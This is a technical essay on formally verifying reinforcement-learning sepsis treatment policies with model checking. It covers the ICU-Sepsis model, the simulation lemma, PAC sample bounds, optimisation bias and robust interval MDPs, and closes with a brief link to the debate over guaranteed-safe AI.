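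A shield of this kind inherits every error in its model. Suppose two doses lead directly to survival or death, with true survival probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, and the records contain 21 uses of each. By chance, the worse dose will have more survivors about one time in three. Whenever the policy chose the better dose, a shield based on those counts would then replace it with the worse one, even if the policy had learned from better evidence. One response is to compute the shield for a range of possible models instead of a single one.

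### The induced chain and its queries

After training, COOL-MC built the induced Markov chain from the network's choices. The chain has the same 717 states as the full model because the policy can reach all of them. It has 35,045 transitions, about 69 per cent fewer than the full model's 112,821. This reduction makes little difference for a model this small. Gross argues that the method would still work on models too large to analyse whole, but this study does not test that.

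| Event under the trained policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival | 0.8751 |
| Death | 0.1249 |
| Survival with no fluids or vasopressors at any step | 0.2159 |
| Maximum fluids without vasopressors at some step | 0.5414 |
| Maximum fluids with maximum vasopressors at some step | 0.1029 |

Exact verification adds little for the survival figure alone. Simulating ten thousand patients would give the same answer to within about 0.7 percentage points, and the errors in the table are probably larger than that. The advantage is greater for rare events. If a dangerous sequence occurs in one episode out of 100,000, a set of ten thousand simulations will miss it about nine times out of ten, but a model checker will include it.

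Querying whole courses of treatment can also give different results from counting states. The network chooses maximum fluids with maximum vasopressors in only 2.8 per cent of states, yet about 10 per cent of patients receive that combination at some point. It most often chooses neither fluids nor vasopressors (32.4 per cent of states), followed by maximum fluids alone (20.4 per cent).

"Maximum fluids" can mean as little as about 530 millilitres in four hours. The probability of receiving it at least once is 0.5414, but this doesn't indicate for how long. Patients who got no fluids or vasopressors may still have received other intensive care.

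The same labels could be used to check for the abrupt changes in vasopressor dose that concern Choudhary and colleagues. The query P=?(◇(vp4 ∧ P>0(X vp0))) gives the probability of reaching a state where the policy gives the highest dose and may give none at the next step. Gross does not report this probability. Preventing such sudden stops is harder, because COOL-MC can only verify policies that depend on the current state alone.

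To use these figures, a hospital system would also have to select actions exactly as the verified policy did. PPO produces a probability for each action, but the sepsis study verifies a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested whether this simplification matters, using policies for three simple games. In one based on Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and must avoid falling objects, the probability of a collision was 0 if the policy always took its most probable action and 1 if it chose at random according to its probabilities. In the other two games, both versions gave the same results.

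### Which measurements the network used

Gross also used two methods to examine which of the 47 inputs the network depended on. In feature pruning, COOL-MC cuts all of the network's connections from one input, rebuilds the Markov chain and recalculates survival. A large drop means the policy needed that input. Permutation ranking leaves the network unchanged, shuffles one input's values among the states, and measures how much the choice of action changes.

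Both methods identified the same variable, the total volume of fluid given over the previous four hours. Removing it caused the largest drop in survival, and it was the most important input in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This works in the model because past doses and the patient's condition are correlated. It could fail for a patient who has received too little fluid, if the network follows one small dose with another.

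This is the study's most useful result, and it cannot be inferred from the survival figure. A network that relied mainly on blood pressure would also have a survival probability of 0.8751 if it chose the same actions at the centroids.

The ranking shows which input matters most, but it does not establish that the others hardly matter or that the network is repeating the last dose. The network only had to tell about 700 centroids apart, which it could have done in many ways, and another training run might have produced a network that relied on a different input. The interpretation also depends on which four hours the variable covers. If it includes the fluid given in the same block as the recorded treatment, it is close to a copy of what the clinicians did and would naturally help a network copy a policy built from their common choices.

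The verification covers the network's behaviour only at the centroids, which real patients will almost never match exactly. A hospital could assign each patient to the nearest cluster and use the verified action for it, but a lookup table would do that just as well. If the hospital gave the network the patient's actual measurements, the network might output actions that nobody had verified. Gross gives possible generalisation to unseen patients as a reason for training a network, but the 0.8751 does not cover that use. COOL-MC can alter the inputs slightly and verify the policy again, which would be a sensible next test.

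### What matching the optimum shows

Storm found the best policy in the table, the network was trained to copy it, a shield derived from the same table corrected the network, and Storm then checked the result against the table. A survival probability close to 0.8751 is therefore expected. The check could still have failed, since the network might have copied some actions wrongly or PPO might have moved it away from the optimum. It therefore tests the training and the software, but no step used information about patients that was not already in the table.

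Choudhary and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on the same model without this help. The best of them, including PPO, reached an average survival of 0.86, and PPO needed about 387,000 episodes to get there. Gross's figure was slightly higher after 25,000 episodes, most likely because of the head start.

Gross contrasts verification with the method Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, which was to estimate a policy's value statistically from records of patients whose treatment had not been chosen by that policy. Gross points out that such estimates have sampling error, whereas model checking gives exact probabilities. That is true, but the statistical method is meant to estimate what would happen to patients, and its error reflects how little evidence the records provide about that. Model checking calculates what follows from the transition table, which it takes as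 given, so the sampling error in the table's entries does not appear in the result.

### States with one admissible action

In a state with only one admissible action, ICU-Sepsis gives all 25 actions the same transition probabilities, which matters when verifying a policy on it. Suppose that in some state clinicians gave one combination of fluids and vasopressors 60 times, with 6 deaths at the next step, and gave each of the other 24 combinations 20 times or fewer. Only the common combination is admissible, so the model assigns its 0.1 probability of death at the next step to all 25 combinations.

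A policy that withholds all fluids and vasopressors in this state will get the same survival probability as one that gives the usual dose, even if every patient in that state was treated. A shield that permits all equally optimal actions would permit all 25, and cloning would copy whichever one the solver returned. In econirl, a software library that includes this model, action 0 is no fluids and no vasopressors, so a solver that keeps the first of several tied actions would recommend no treatment.

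The problem should be rare elsewhere if the policy is optimal. When a state's admissible actions differ in value, their average is lower than the value of the best one, so an optimal policy will choose an admissible action. It can choose an untested dose only where the admissible actions are all equally good, which includes any state with just one.

All this is an inference from the published formula, and Gross's encoding may work differently. The paper assumes that all actions are available in all states, but its transition counts suggest otherwise. An inadmissible action can lead to any state that an admissible one can, so a model with 25 actions per state should have many times more transitions than a chain with one. The full model has only 3.2 times as many. The simplest explanation is that the encoding contains about three actions per state, presumably the admissible ones. The bounds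 on survival would be the same whether it contained those or all 25. But the network can still output any of the 25 actions, and if it picked one missing from the encoding, one would need to know which probabilities the chain used.

Choudhary and colleagues do not claim that their rule predicts the effects of untested doses. They say that ideally inadmissible actions would be left out altogether. A reviewer can use their published list, `admissibleActions.txt`, to count the states with only one admissible action and check whether the policy chooses it in each. The patient clusters are states 0 to 712, because the PyPI download page for the model's software, *The ICU-Sepsis Environment*, lists 713 as death and 714 as survival.

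A better check would use COOL-MC's labels to mark every state where the policy's action is inadmissible as "untested". A reviewer could then compute P=?(◇ untested), the probability that a patient ever receives a dose whose effect the model does not estimate. Any safety claim should include this probability alongside the survival probability. If it is above zero, the reviewer can replace the untested doses and verify again without retraining. In a study of blood-bank orders for platelets, Gross similarly replaced medium-large orders with smaller ones and found that the probabilities of running out or overfilling the store hardly changed. For a sepsis state with one admissible action, substituting the usual dose would not change the survival probability, because the two doses have identical effects in the model.

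### Whether a model can support a guarantee

Reliance on a model is also central to a wider dispute in AI safety. The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the sepsis study, these correspond to the transition table, the PCTL formulas and Storm. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* disputes that such models can be accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world.

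ICU-Sepsis supports Dickson's side fairly well. It covers only two treatments, yet it cannot represent the harm of stopping one of them abruptly, and changing one threshold moved its best survival probability by 8 percentage points. If a model of one disease in one hospital has these problems, a model of everything a general-purpose AI system might affect would be much harder to get right.

However, people could find these faults because the model was explicit. Choudhary and colleagues tested the effect of changing the threshold, and anyone can look up which doses the model has no data on. An unexplained judgement that a policy seems safe would be harder to challenge.

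How accurate the model has to be also depends on the claim. A claim that 87 per cent of patients will survive needs good estimates almost everywhere in the model, while a step-wise claim about which doses a policy can select needs no transition probabilities. A defender of world models can argue for an intermediate requirement, that the model be cautious rather than accurate. If it never understates the probability of harm, a guarantee based on it holds even if its estimates are wrong. The ICU-Sepsis table does not meet this requirement because its entries are best estimates, which can err in either direction.

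## How far an error in the model can move a verified number

The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far errors in a model's transition probabilities can move a value computed from it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. For a survival probability, the limit is the expected number of steps multiplied by the largest error at any one step.

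### Replacing one step at a time

Fix a policy. Under that policy, let v(s) be the true probability of eventual survival from state s, P(s′|s) the true probability that the next state is s′, and P̂(s′|s) the model's probability of the same transition. Assume that the model and the true process start with the same mix of patients.

Now imagine patients whose first k steps follow the model and whose later steps follow the true process, and let W(k) be their survival probability. W(0) is the true value. As k grows, almost every episode ends within the first k steps, so W(k) approaches the verified value. The total error is therefore the sum of the changes from W(0) to W(1), from W(1) to W(2) and so on, and each change comes from replacing a single step:

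W(k+1) − W(k) = the sum over s of q(k, s) × [the sum over s′ of (P̂(s′|s) − P(s′|s)) × v(s′)].

Here q(k, s) is the probability, in the model, that a patient is still in treatment and in state s after k steps. The square bracket is the error that one modelled step introduces into a patient's chance of survival. It cannot exceed the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, because v always lies between 0 and 1. If that distance is at most ε in every state, the change from W(k) to W(k+1) is at most ε times the probability of still being in treatment after k steps. Adding up those probabilities over all k gives the expected number of steps, so

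|verified survival − true survival| ≤ ε × expected number of steps in the model.

The four-state model provides a check on the lemma. Under the a0 policy, the verified survival was 0.86, and it fell to 0.72 when the true chance of survival from the intermediate state was 0.6 instead of 0.8. The distance is 0.2 in that state and zero at the start. Patients reach the intermediate state with probability 0.7, so the exact shift is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The lemma applies the largest error to every step, so with an average of 1.7 steps, its bound on the shift is 1.7 × 0.2 = 0.34.

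*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when an AI agent can trust a learned model of its environment, proves the same identity with the two processes swapped, so that it counts steps in the true process. Counting steps in the model is more convenient here because a model checker can compute that number. The paper also extends the bound to processes in which a patient's history matters. The error must then be small for every possible history, and a correct average is not enough. In the earlier example of pooled histories, the error for patients treated with a0 is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the shift is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07.

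Many models discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. A change at step k+1 then counts only γ to the power k, and the limit for a reward of 1 on survival becomes ε / (1 − γ), however long the episodes are. The textbook form is looser because it allows a reward of up to R at every step, so the future reward at stake can be as large as R / (1 − γ). If the rewards themselves are known exactly, the limit is

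γ × R × ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this bound allows an error of 99 in a value that cannot exceed 100. For treatment episodes that end after a few days, a bound that counts expected steps is much more informative. ICU-Sepsis has no discount, so it needs the step-counting form.

### Eleven steps of treatment

In ICU-Sepsis, the optimal policy has a survival probability of 0.88 and an average episode length of 10.99 steps. An error of 0.01 per step could therefore shift that probability by up to 0.01 × 10.99 ≈ 0.11. The estimated clinicians' policy has a survival probability of 0.78 in the same model, so the error could erase the optimal policy's advantage of 0.10.

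A simplified model with a single clinical state shows that this can happen. At each four-hour step, the episode ends in survival with probability 0.080 or death with probability 0.011, and otherwise treatment continues. The overall probability of survival is then 0.88 and the average episode lasts 10.99 steps, as in ICU-Sepsis. If the true probabilities are 0.070 and 0.021, the error per step is 0.01 and true survival is 0.77. The true risk of dying at each step is nearly double the risk in the model.

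Comparing two policies inside the model is even riskier because both values can be wrong. The clinicians' episodes last 9.22 steps on average, so the difference could be off by 0.01 × (10.99 + 9.22) = 0.20. It is better to take the clinicians' survival rate, 0.77, directly from the records and use the model only for the new policy's value.

A sharper bound would not change much. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a bound that grows more slowly than the transition error. It improves on simply adding the errors from each step mainly when errors are large or episodes are long, because once the modelled and true paths have separated, later errors cannot separate them again. Over 11 steps with an error of 0.01 per step, the probability that the paths separate is 1 − 0.99¹¹ = 0.105, compared with 0.11 from simple addition. In the single-state example above, simple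 addition is exact.

### When errors cancel

The lemma describes the worst case, in which every error is as large as possible and shifts survival in the same direction. The exact sum behind it contains positive and negative terms, which can offset one another.

Gross's verified chain has 35,045 transitions from 717 states, an average of about 49 possible next states for each. If all 49 were equally likely and the records contained 100 uses of the treatment, sampling error would produce an expected total variation distance of about 0.27 between the estimated and true probabilities. Over 10.99 steps, the lemma would then allow a shift of almost 3, which is no constraint because a probability can't change by more than 1.

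But most of that error moves patients between states with similar prospects. Suppose the survival chances of the possible next states have a standard deviation of 0.1, which is roughly what the model's survival rate and episode length imply. With 100 observations, one step typically adds an error of 0.1/√100 = 0.01 to a patient's estimated chance of survival. If the errors in the 713 clinical states are independent and patients visit all the states equally often, the typical error in overall survival over an average episode of 10.99 steps is only 10.99 × 0.01/√713, or about 0.004. This calculation also assumes that the choice of policy didn't depend on the estimates.

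Errors with a common cause add up instead of cancelling. For example, unrecorded severity can make the model understate the benefit of vasopressors in many states. Early errors can also affect later steps by putting simulated people in the wrong states. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) separates this source of error from error in the response predicted for a given state.

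Some errors have no effect. Zhu and colleagues construct a model whose total variation error is 1, the maximum, but which still gives every policy its exact value. The model always gets one feature of the next state wrong, but the reward does not depend on that feature. They also show that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions. If two doses have true success probabilities of 0.50 and 0.49, and the model has 0.50 and 0.51, an error of 0.02 makes the model rank the worse dose first. A reversed ranking does little harm when the two actions are nearly equally good, and in this example choosing the worse dose lowers the probability of success by only 0.01.

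A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to the accuracy of a verified number. The model-based survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the data instead of the largest error anywhere. This version needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that produced the data. A model may predict the results of clinicians' usual treatments well and still be wrong about a policy that often chooses other treatments.

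### Ruling out an error of 0.01

Zhu and colleagues also calculate how much fresh data would guarantee a given accuracy throughout a table. Let D be the number of states, m the number of state-action pairs and n the number of new observations for each pair. With probability at least 1 − α, every row of the newly estimated table is within

a = √[(D × ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2n)]

of the truth in total variation distance. This is a PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct"), meaning that it holds with a stated confidence over the random draw of the data.

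The formula comes from counting the ways an estimate can go wrong. For one fixed set of next states, the chance that its estimated probability is off by more than a is at most 2 × exp(−2na²). Each of the m rows has 2^D such sets. The formula keeps the total chance of any such error to at most α/2, leaving the other half of α for errors in the rewards.

ICU-Sepsis has D = 716 and m = 17,900. For 95 per cent confidence α is 0.05, so D × ln 2 is 496.3 and ln(4m/α) is 14.2. Solving for an error of 0.01 gives

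n = (496.3 + 14.2) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 2.55 million observations per row,

or about 45.7 billion in total. The records behind ICU-Sepsis contain roughly 226,000 transitions. Asking for 99 per cent confidence would add only about 8,000 observations per row, while halving the permitted error would quadruple the total.

The assumptions are even harder to meet than the number. The states must form a true MDP whose probabilities do not change during the audit. The auditors must also be able to draw independent samples of what follows any treatment in any state, including doses that clinicians avoid as dangerous. They can do this with a simulator but not with patients.

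The audit is a sufficient condition, and weaker aims require less data. If auditors already knew which 49 next states were possible in each row, and checked only the 713 rows that one policy uses, they would need about 225,000 observations per row and 160 million overall. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that learning a nearly optimal policy takes a number of episodes proportional to the number of state-action pairs, the cube of the episode length and the inverse square of the permitted error. The full audit's data requirement has an additional factor for the number of next states, because every row must be accurate, whether or not a good policy would use it.

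The number of observations needed to tell two treatments apart unavoidably scales with the inverse square of the difference between their success probabilities. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the observations needed to decide whether a treatment with a success probability of either 0.51 or 0.49 is better than one with 0.50. With a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction, the limit works out at about 1,660 observations of the first treatment.

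Measuring one policy's survival probability directly would take far fewer patients. By the same kind of calculation, treating about 18,400 patients under the policy would establish that probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, without assuming that the states form an MDP. But the result would apply only to that policy, and getting it would mean treating thousands of patients according to an unproven rule.

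### Choosing the best estimate

Sampling errors are least likely to cancel when the policy has been optimised. Suppose two doses both have a true survival probability of 0.8, and each estimate is independently 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance. Neither estimate is biased. An optimiser picks the dose with the higher estimate, which is 0.9 three times in four, so the average estimate for the chosen dose is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85. Patients who receive that dose still survive with probability 0.8. With five such doses, the average estimate would be 0.894.

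Optimisation bias, the overestimate that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate, is largest when the options are similar and the data are few, because chance then decides which estimate is highest. If one dose is clearly better than the rest, it will usually have the highest estimate anyway, and the bias will be small. If three doses each have a true survival probability of 0.8 and each is given to 25 patients, the highest of the three estimates averages about 0.87.

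In a model with many steps, the overestimates accumulate. The optimiser calculates a treatment's value from the values of the states it leads to, and those values already assume that the treatment that looks best in each state will be chosen. The errors in the chosen policy tend to have the same sign, so the total error is closer to the lemma's worst case than it would be for a policy fixed in advance, whose errors can cancel.

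A rough calculation suggests that this could matter a great deal in ICU-Sepsis. Suppose every state has three equally good admissible actions with 100 observations each, about the average count. As before, the typical error in the survival expected after one step is 0.01. The largest of three such errors averages about 0.0085, which adds up to 0.09 over 10.99 steps. The best policy would then appear about nine percentage points better than the others in the model, close to the ten-point advantage in the actual model. The real counts are uneven and some treatments surely are better than others, so the calculation shows that selection alone could produce an advantage of that size, but not that it did.

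Exact verification does not remove this bias, and a more thorough search can make it worse. The bias probably explains the jump in optimal survival at a transition threshold of 5. Choudhary and colleagues found no such jump for Sarsa, the weakest of their five learning algorithms, which scored 0.79 in both models. An estimate based on patients whose data were not used to build the model or choose the policy would avoid this bias.

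### "Never" and "almost surely"

Some properties have no numerical margin. "The policy never leads to cardiac arrest" means that the probability of cardiac arrest is exactly 0, and "the patient almost surely leaves the ventilator" means that the probability of leaving it is exactly 1. In a finite model, such claims depend entirely on which transitions exist. The size of the non-zero transition probabilities doesn't matter, which may make the claims look more robust than they are.

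If the model has no transition to cardiac arrest and the true probability is 0.001 per step, the error over 11 steps is at most 0.011. A claim that the probability of cardiac arrest is below 0.02 would still be true, but a claim that it never happens would be false. The effect is larger for a system without a fixed end. If a pump adjusts a dose every five minutes and its model omits a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure at each adjustment, the model gives a probability of 0 for eventual failure. The true probability is 1, and the first failure comes after about 35 days on average. The simulation lemma gives no useful limit on this error because the expected number of steps in the model is infinite.

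Collecting more data does not completely solve the problem. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) examines whether samples from an unknown MDP can establish that a given policy reaches a target with probability 1. The proof would be a ranking supermartingale, a function that assigns each state a non-negative number. Until the policy reaches the target, this number must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step. The expected number of remaining steps is one such function, since it falls by an average of exactly one per step. In a finite MDP, a ranking supermartingale exists only if the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

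Akshay and colleagues first prove that no sample size based only on the numbers of states and actions and the desired confidence is always enough to learn a certificate, or to check one that someone else proposes. In their example, a process enters a state from which it moves to the target with probability ε at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Until that move is observed, the data look the same as if the target were unreachable. If the process always enters that state, a 95 per cent chance of seeing the move requires about 3,000 samples when ε is 0.001 and about 3 million when ε is one in a million. Since ε can be smaller still, the number of samples required has no upper limit.

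The same difficulty applies to claims that an event never happens. If a treatment has been used 3,000 times without a cardiac arrest, a true risk of 0.001 per use is still compatible with the data at the 95 per cent level.

The positive result also requires a known lower limit on every non-zero transition probability, so that enough sampling will eventually reveal even rare transitions. The method learns an approximate model, computes the expected number of steps to the target from each state in that model, and uses this function as a certificate for the true process. The certificate is valid for the true process if the model's error, summed over all its entries, is less than 1 divided by the largest expected number of steps from any state.

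The number of samples needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the distance to the target, meaning the fewest transitions needed to reach it from the farthest state. With a lower limit of 0.01 and a distance of only three transitions, the proof requires a total model error of about 2 in 100 million. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth is necessary.

Their experiments suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary. They computed certificates on seven small models, then altered the transition probabilities to create the "true" processes. All seven certificates remained valid, including three for which the sufficient condition failed. In a model with 100 states, the largest expected number of steps was 10,667, so the condition failed by a wide margin, yet the function still fell by at least 0.958 per step. But the alterations were very small, with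 a total error of at most 0.02 across each model, and tables estimated from hospital records have much larger errors.

In medicine, the main obstacle is that the lower limit is unknown. No one knows the probability of the rarest complication of sepsis treatment, whereas an engineer may know the smallest failure probability built into a simulated device. The smallest non-zero entry in the ICU-Sepsis table is not a reliable substitute, because an event that clinicians saw once in 50 uses of a treatment gets the entry 0.02 whatever its true probability is.

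A safety claim about patients should replace "never" with a numerical limit that allows for events too rare to appear in the records. The model can also include every harmful transition that clinicians consider possible. Where the records contain no examples of a transition, an interval MDP can assign it a small range of probabilities.

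## Verifying against a range of possible models

Robust verification replaces each estimated transition probability with a set of values that contains the true one with known confidence. An MDP with such sets is called a robust MDP. In the most common kind, the interval MDP, each transition probability may lie anywhere in a given interval. Robust verification then computes a policy's lowest survival probability over every model that the sets allow. If the true model is one of them, the policy's true survival probability is at least that high. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Garud Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, 2005) developed the standard methods. Unlike the simulation lemma, this approach accounts for uncertainty separately for each combination of state and treatment.

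### From 25 cases to a worst case

Suppose clinicians gave a treatment to 25 patients in the same state, and 20 of them stabilised. Assume for now that the probability of later survival is exactly 0.95 for stabilised patients and 0.60 for the others. The estimated probability of stabilising is 20/25 = 0.8, so the estimated probability of survival is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88.

A Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities reasonably compatible with a count. For 20 out of 25, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.93. If the true chance of stabilising were 0.59, a result of 20 or more would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.93, a result of 20 or fewer would be equally rare. At the lower limit, survival is 0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.81. A requirement that at least 80 per cent of patients survive is therefore met across the whole interval,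 but a requirement of 85 per cent is not met at the lower limit, although the estimate of 0.88 would satisfy both.

A published table of probabilities is not enough for robust verification, because the interval around each probability depends on the number of cases as well as the fraction. A probability of 0.8 could come from 20 cases out of 25 or from 2,000 out of 2,500.

### Robust value iteration

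In a full model, most treatments have many possible next states, and the worst-case probabilities must still add up to 1. Robust value iteration finds them as follows, for a fixed policy:

1. Give survival the value 1, and give death and every other state the value 0.
2. In each state, take the policy's treatment and sort the possible next states by their current value, lowest first.
3. Give each next state the lower limit of its interval.
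4. Hand out the remaining probability in order, filling the lowest-valued state up to its upper limit before moving to the next.
5. Average the next states' values with these probabilities. The result is the state's new value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the values stop changing.

Treatment A in the earlier counting example shows one pass through steps 2 to 5. Clinicians gave it 40 times, and the later survival figures are again 0.95 and 0.60.

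| Next state | Count | 95% interval | Later survival | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 2 | 0.006 to 0.169 | 0 | 0.169 |
| Worse | 8 | 0.091 to 0.356 | 0.60 | 0.243 |
| Stable | 30 | 0.588 to 0.873 | 0.95 | 0.588 |

The three lower limits add up to 0.685, which leaves 0.315 to assign. Adding 0.163 to death brings it to its upper limit, and the remaining 0.152 goes to the "worse" state. The probability of survival falls from an estimated 0.83 to a worst case of 0.70. No other permitted distribution gives a lower figure, because moving probability from a worse next state to a better one can only raise the average.

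To find the policy with the best worst case, the algorithm does this for every treatment in a state and keeps the highest result. As an equation, with V(s) for the worst-case survival from state s and P(s, a) for the set of permitted distributions, this is

V(s) = max over a of [min over μ in P(s, a) of the sum over s′ of μ(s′) × V(s′)].

Small counts distort an optimiser's choices much less when it uses these values. Treatment C in the same example had eight survivors out of eight, but the lower limit of its 95 per cent interval for survival is only 0.63. A treatment that nobody gave in a state has an interval from 0 to 1 for every next state, so its worst case is immediate death rather than the average that ICU-Sepsis assigns.

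### Rows that vary independently

Each row of the table gives the next-state probabilities for one state and one treatment. Working through the states one at a time is possible only if these rows vary independently, an assumption called rectangularity. It allows the worst cases for all states to occur together, even if no real process would produce that combination. For example, a vasopressor could have its weakest plausible effect in one state and its strongest in a nearly identical one.

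If the true uncertainties are linked, assuming rectangularity makes the set of models larger than necessary. The guarantee still holds but is more pessimistic. Without the assumption, the calculation is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

### Sharing out the permitted error

A 95 per cent interval may miss the true value 5 per cent of the time. Gross's sepsis model has 112,821 transitions, so with a separate 95 per cent interval for each, as many as 5,600 could be wrong. The usual remedy is to divide the 5 per cent equally among the intervals, so that each may miss with probability 0.05/112,821, or about 4.4 in 10 million. This gives a PAC guarantee for the whole model, meaning that all the intervals are correct together with at least 95 per cent confidence.

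Many studies calculate the intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n observations is likely to be from the true probability. If an interval may miss with probability γ, it extends

√[ln(2/γ) / (2n)]

on either side of the estimate. With 25 observations and the divided budget, that is 0.55. The lower limit for the chance of stabilising drops from 0.59 to 0.25, and worst-case survival drops from 0.81 to about 0.69. With 250 observations and the same proportions, it would be 0.82.

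This large penalty protects against the optimisation bias described earlier. Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the worst-case value is valid for every policy, including one that an optimiser chose from the same data for its high estimated value. An analyst who fixed a policy before seeing the data could divide the allowed error probability among only the rows that the policy uses.

Some of the 112,821 transitions may belong to the copied rows for untested doses, which are not separate estimates and so need no share of the budget. Removing them would hardly matter, because the width depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals. With a third as many intervals, the worst case would still be 0.69. Including transitions that never appear in the records has a slightly larger effect. Covering every combination of 716 states, 25 actions and 716 next states requires 12.8 million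 intervals, and the worst case becomes 0.66.

The choice of formula matters most for rare events. With the divided budget, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a Clopper–Pearson interval raises the worst case in the 25-patient example only from 0.69 to 0.70. But for an event that occurred in 2 of 100 cases, the upper limit falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

Better formulas would probably not be enough for ICU-Sepsis. The average row in Gross's verified chain has about 49 possible next states. Suppose a treatment was recorded 100 times and led to each of these states about twice. Even an undivided 95 per cent interval for 2 out of 100 runs from 0.002 to 0.070. The lower limits add up to only 0.12, so in the worst case more than nine-tenths of the patients could go to the 13 worst states. If the survival chances of the next states have a standard deviation of 0.1, as assumed earlier, one such step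 lowers expected survival by about 0.11. Over 11 steps, a verified survival probability of 0.88 could shrink to almost nothing. This rough calculation suggests that a straightforward interval version of the model would guarantee very little.

### Using known relations between probabilities

Intervals become much narrower when many transition probabilities depend on a few shared quantities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is a weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities, with known weights. Each transition's interval therefore also limits the possible values of the two reliabilities. The paper's method finds the values that satisfy all these limits, then uses them to calculate a narrower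 interval for each transition.

Schnitzer and colleagues compared this method with ordinary intervals, using the same 100,000 simulated runs and 99.9 per cent confidence. For a rover model with about 192,000 states, the range for the policy's success probability narrowed from 0–0.797 with ordinary intervals to 0.488–0.515 with the new ones. For an aircraft collision model, where ordinary intervals already worked fairly well, it narrowed from 0.67–0.814 to 0.719–0.767. The ordinary method already pooled the data for transitions with identical formulas, so these gains come from the less obvious relations between transitions.

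The engineer of a simulated rover knows those formulas, but ICU-Sepsis has none, and its estimates for different states are unrelated. Someone could propose a formula based on physiology, for example one in which a vasopressor changes the odds of stabilising by the same factor in several groups of states. But if the formula were wrong, the method could produce narrow intervals that exclude the true value.

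The limits offer a partial check on the formulas. If the formulas are right, the probability that no values of the shared quantities satisfy all the limits is at most 0.1 per cent at this confidence level, so an empty set is strong evidence against them. Ordinary intervals cannot provide this warning, because they always contain the estimates themselves. A non-empty set is much weaker evidence for the formulas, since sparse data produce limits so wide that even a bad formula can fit.

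### When the environment itself varies

The methods described so far assume one unknown process, but a treatment policy might be used in many hospitals. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) studies policies for environments drawn from an unknown distribution, such as the different wind conditions a drone might fly in. For most of their tests, the researchers sampled 600 environments and used half for training. For each of the other 300, they learned an interval MDP from up to a million simulated runs and calculated the trained policy's worst-case performance. They used the lowest of the 300 results as the guarantee.

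For the drone, the guaranteed probability of reaching the target without a crash was 0.71. With 99 per cent confidence, the policy does worse than this in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. When Schnitzer and colleagues tried 1,000 new ones, it did worse in 0.3 per cent. Using intervals lowered the guarantee very little, since the policy's true minimum over the sampled environments was 0.711. Users can discard the worst results to get a higher guarantee, but with a higher risk that the policy falls below it in a new environment. Discarding ten raises the limit on that risk from 2.7 to 7.5 per cent.

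This limit depends largely on the number of environments. If the policy's performance in each of the 300 were known exactly, the limit would be about 1.5 per cent, because if a greater share of environments were bad, the chance of 300 random draws missing all of them would be less than 1 per cent. With ten hospitals, the same calculation gives 37 per cent. Even perfect measurements at ten hospitals could not rule out that, at a third of all hospitals, the policy performs worse than its worst result among the ten. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals are a random sample, which is unlikely to be true of hospitals that share their records.

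In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) avoid intervals on transition probabilities by running the policy and counting successes. They need one confidence limit per environment instead of one per transition, so each limit's share of the error budget does not shrink as the model grows. In a grid world where an agent must cross one of two slippery bridges, they sampled 200 environments and ran the policy 1,000 times in each. Their guarantees were consistently tighter than those from interval MDPs with the same data. On a larger grid, the interval guarantees became much looser, while the direct ones stayed about as close to the policy's real performance as before.

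Direct counting needs no states or transition table, but it requires running the policy. If 880 of 1,000 patients treated under a policy at one hospital survived, the policy's survival probability there would be at least about 0.84 with 99.99 per cent confidence. Collecting those results would require a clinical trial. Running the policy 1,000 times in a simulator is easy, but the resulting guarantee covers only the simulator.

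These guarantees also concern the policy's average performance in a new environment. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that medical decisions may call for a guarantee about a single future episode, since even one failure can be unacceptable. Such a guarantee uses data much less efficiently because it needs a new environment for every run, as patients in the same hospital are not independent evidence about other hospitals.

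### Shields for a range of models

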